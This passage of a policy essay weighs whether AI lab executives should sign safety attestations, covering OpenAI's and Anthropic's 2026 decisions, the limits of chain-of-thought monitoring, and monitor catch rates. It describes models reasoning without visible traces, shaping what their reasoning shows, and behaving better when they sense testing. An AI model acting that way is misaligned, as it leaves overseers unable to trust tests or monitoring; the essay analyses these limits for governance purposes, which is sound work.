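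Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Nobody at OpenAI has to certify anything under threat of personal penalty in this process.

Other pressures favoured the same decisions. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training frees chips for paying customers, and holding back a popular new model avoids a surge in demand. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement about GPT-6.1. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that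 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares, and a serious accident shortly before a listing would be expensive.

These motives are hard to separate from the framework's influence, but a wish to save computing power does not easily explain the 20% in that headline. A company that only wanted to look careful could have published a document with far fewer resources. The chip shortage therefore explains the pauses better than it explains the monitoring.

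The sample is also biased. Outsiders learn that a company has held back a model when the company announces it or a newspaper finds out. They rarely hear about a model that passed narrowly, or one that failed and that leaders released against advice, so the three known cases of restraint don't show how often companies uphold the standards.

Anthropic looked at its own models that same August and decided not to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Anthropic may have been right, as the two companies had different models and safeguards. But each company assessed its own models, and its chief executive's signature would have recorded that assessment without testing it.

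An audit limited to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for SB 53 and the EU code, might not have covered these decisions. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released. It applies to models used inside the company only for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face might count as one of those risks. The framework less clearly covers a decision to stop a training run because the safeguards aren't ready.

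### What a signer could know

An executive asked to certify that a model is safe would have to rely mostly on tests and monitoring. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads an agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down as it works. If the agent plans something forbidden, the monitor may detect the plan in that reasoning.

This evidence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and have become better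 at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitorability to erode. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, though the researchers warn that this ability is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor. The same article calls monitorability a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases, so OpenAI is basing its safety arguments partly on something it expects to weaken.

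Suppose a model does something forbidden in one task out of 1,000, and the company monitors it through 2,000 test tasks. A monitor that catches 90% of violations has about a 17% chance of reporting none, while one that catches only 20% has about a 67% chance. The executive signing the attestation would see the same clean result in both cases, but in the second it is hardly evidence of anything. She needs to know the monitor's catch rate to interpret the result, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

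More tests would help if chance were the only problem, but they help much less if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its own argument, including that such awareness may be more common than the company believes and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities.

The people who signed off the Nimrod could have found the danger by reading the list they were given, but an AI executive could read every page, question every engineer and still not know whether a system is dangerous. The threat of punishment makes people look harder, which helps when looking would reveal the problem. When it wouldn't, the executive can only refuse to sign, accept a risk she can't estimate, or ask the lawyers to weaken the wording.

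Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up monitorability for greater ability. For attestations, this would mean reporting any loss of monitorability in its own right. A signer can know what share of deliberately planted violations the monitor caught last month, whether that share is lower than for the previous model, and what her staff were unable to test. Reporting these facts would not amount to stating that the model is safe, and the report would go out of date with the next model, but a later investigator could check every part of it.

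### Signing before the standards settle

One argument for requiring attestations now is that they create records while people still remember what they did. The reviews of Anthropic show how useful a record can be. METR found the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had set out its evidence, and could compare the public and private wording on research speed because both were written down. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such documents, but now writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

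But Anthropic wrote those reports even though no law made an executive sign them. A legal duty would matter more for a developer that publishes little, or if Anthropic lost interest. New York's experience suggests that such a duty must require a record even from companies that think they are exempt. Suppose every large employer had to sign a statement that it had audited its hiring tool, or that it did not use one and why. The investigators who checked 391 employers would then have found 391 statements. Some would have been false, but an inspector could have checked twenty of them.

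Attestation also names a responsible person, but developers already have people in this position. Jain spoke for OpenAI about GPT-6.1, and Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, publicly defended the redactions while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check. A signed attestation would add something only if it covered more than these people already say.

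If an officer had only signed that the sentence about a factor of two was "true", nothing would have changed. But if the officer had been required to sign that the public version omitted no doubts that would change a reader's view, they would have had to deal with the private remark that the company might well be over the line. METR makes a similar statement when it discloses whether redactions affected its findings, so this kind of attestation is practical.

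A drawback of penalizing wrong statements is that the penalty also falls on people who make informative ones. Anthropic volunteered that it had missed a safeguard for eleven months. If that disclosure had carried the risk of a personal penalty, its lawyers might have preferred a vaguer account. They could have pointed to the finance executives who disclosed weaknesses and then fared worse than those who stayed silent.

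Supporters can also argue that a signature protects employees who object. An engineer who thinks the tests are too weak can be outvoted in a meeting and forgotten, but if the release needs her signature, someone has to explain why it is missing. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Its researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 and the company listened, without any certificate. Others resigned, and could then no longer object from inside the company. A signature from the chief executive alone would do little for either group. The people who ran the tests would have to sign, on a form with space to record doubts.

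The main argument against all this is that it would entrench weak practice. Once a regulator accepts one kind of evidence, consultants start selling it and companies have little reason to look for something better. New York City's Local Law 144 is a mild example. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm that built software to automate compliance with the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they describe the law's requirements as a minimum set of tests and report problems including unreliable data and the impact ratio itself. The firm's broader auditing method goes further, but its product for the city's employers is tailored to the minimum.

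Practice is changing faster among frontier developers than in hiring, so a fixed standard would do more harm. If the law had accepted a survey of 16 employees as adequate evidence in February 2026, Anthropic could have repeated it in August. According to Axios, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. An officer who certified full compliance in July would have been applying a framework that mostly reflected the concerns of three years earlier.

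This objection is strongest against signed claims of adequacy, because these make today's methods the standard for what is enough. It is weaker against signed statements of fact, such as which tests a company ran, the results, and what it could not test, because a company can improve its methods and still list them truthfully.

Letting a company change its thresholds also carries a risk, as the weapons threshold shows. The company that rewrites a threshold is the one that would have to act if its models crossed it, and it tends to become dissatisfied with the old wording just as its models get close. A regulator could allow the change but require the company to report, for one more cycle, whether its models would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic came close to doing this in its August report when it acknowledged that its models might significantly help an attacker.
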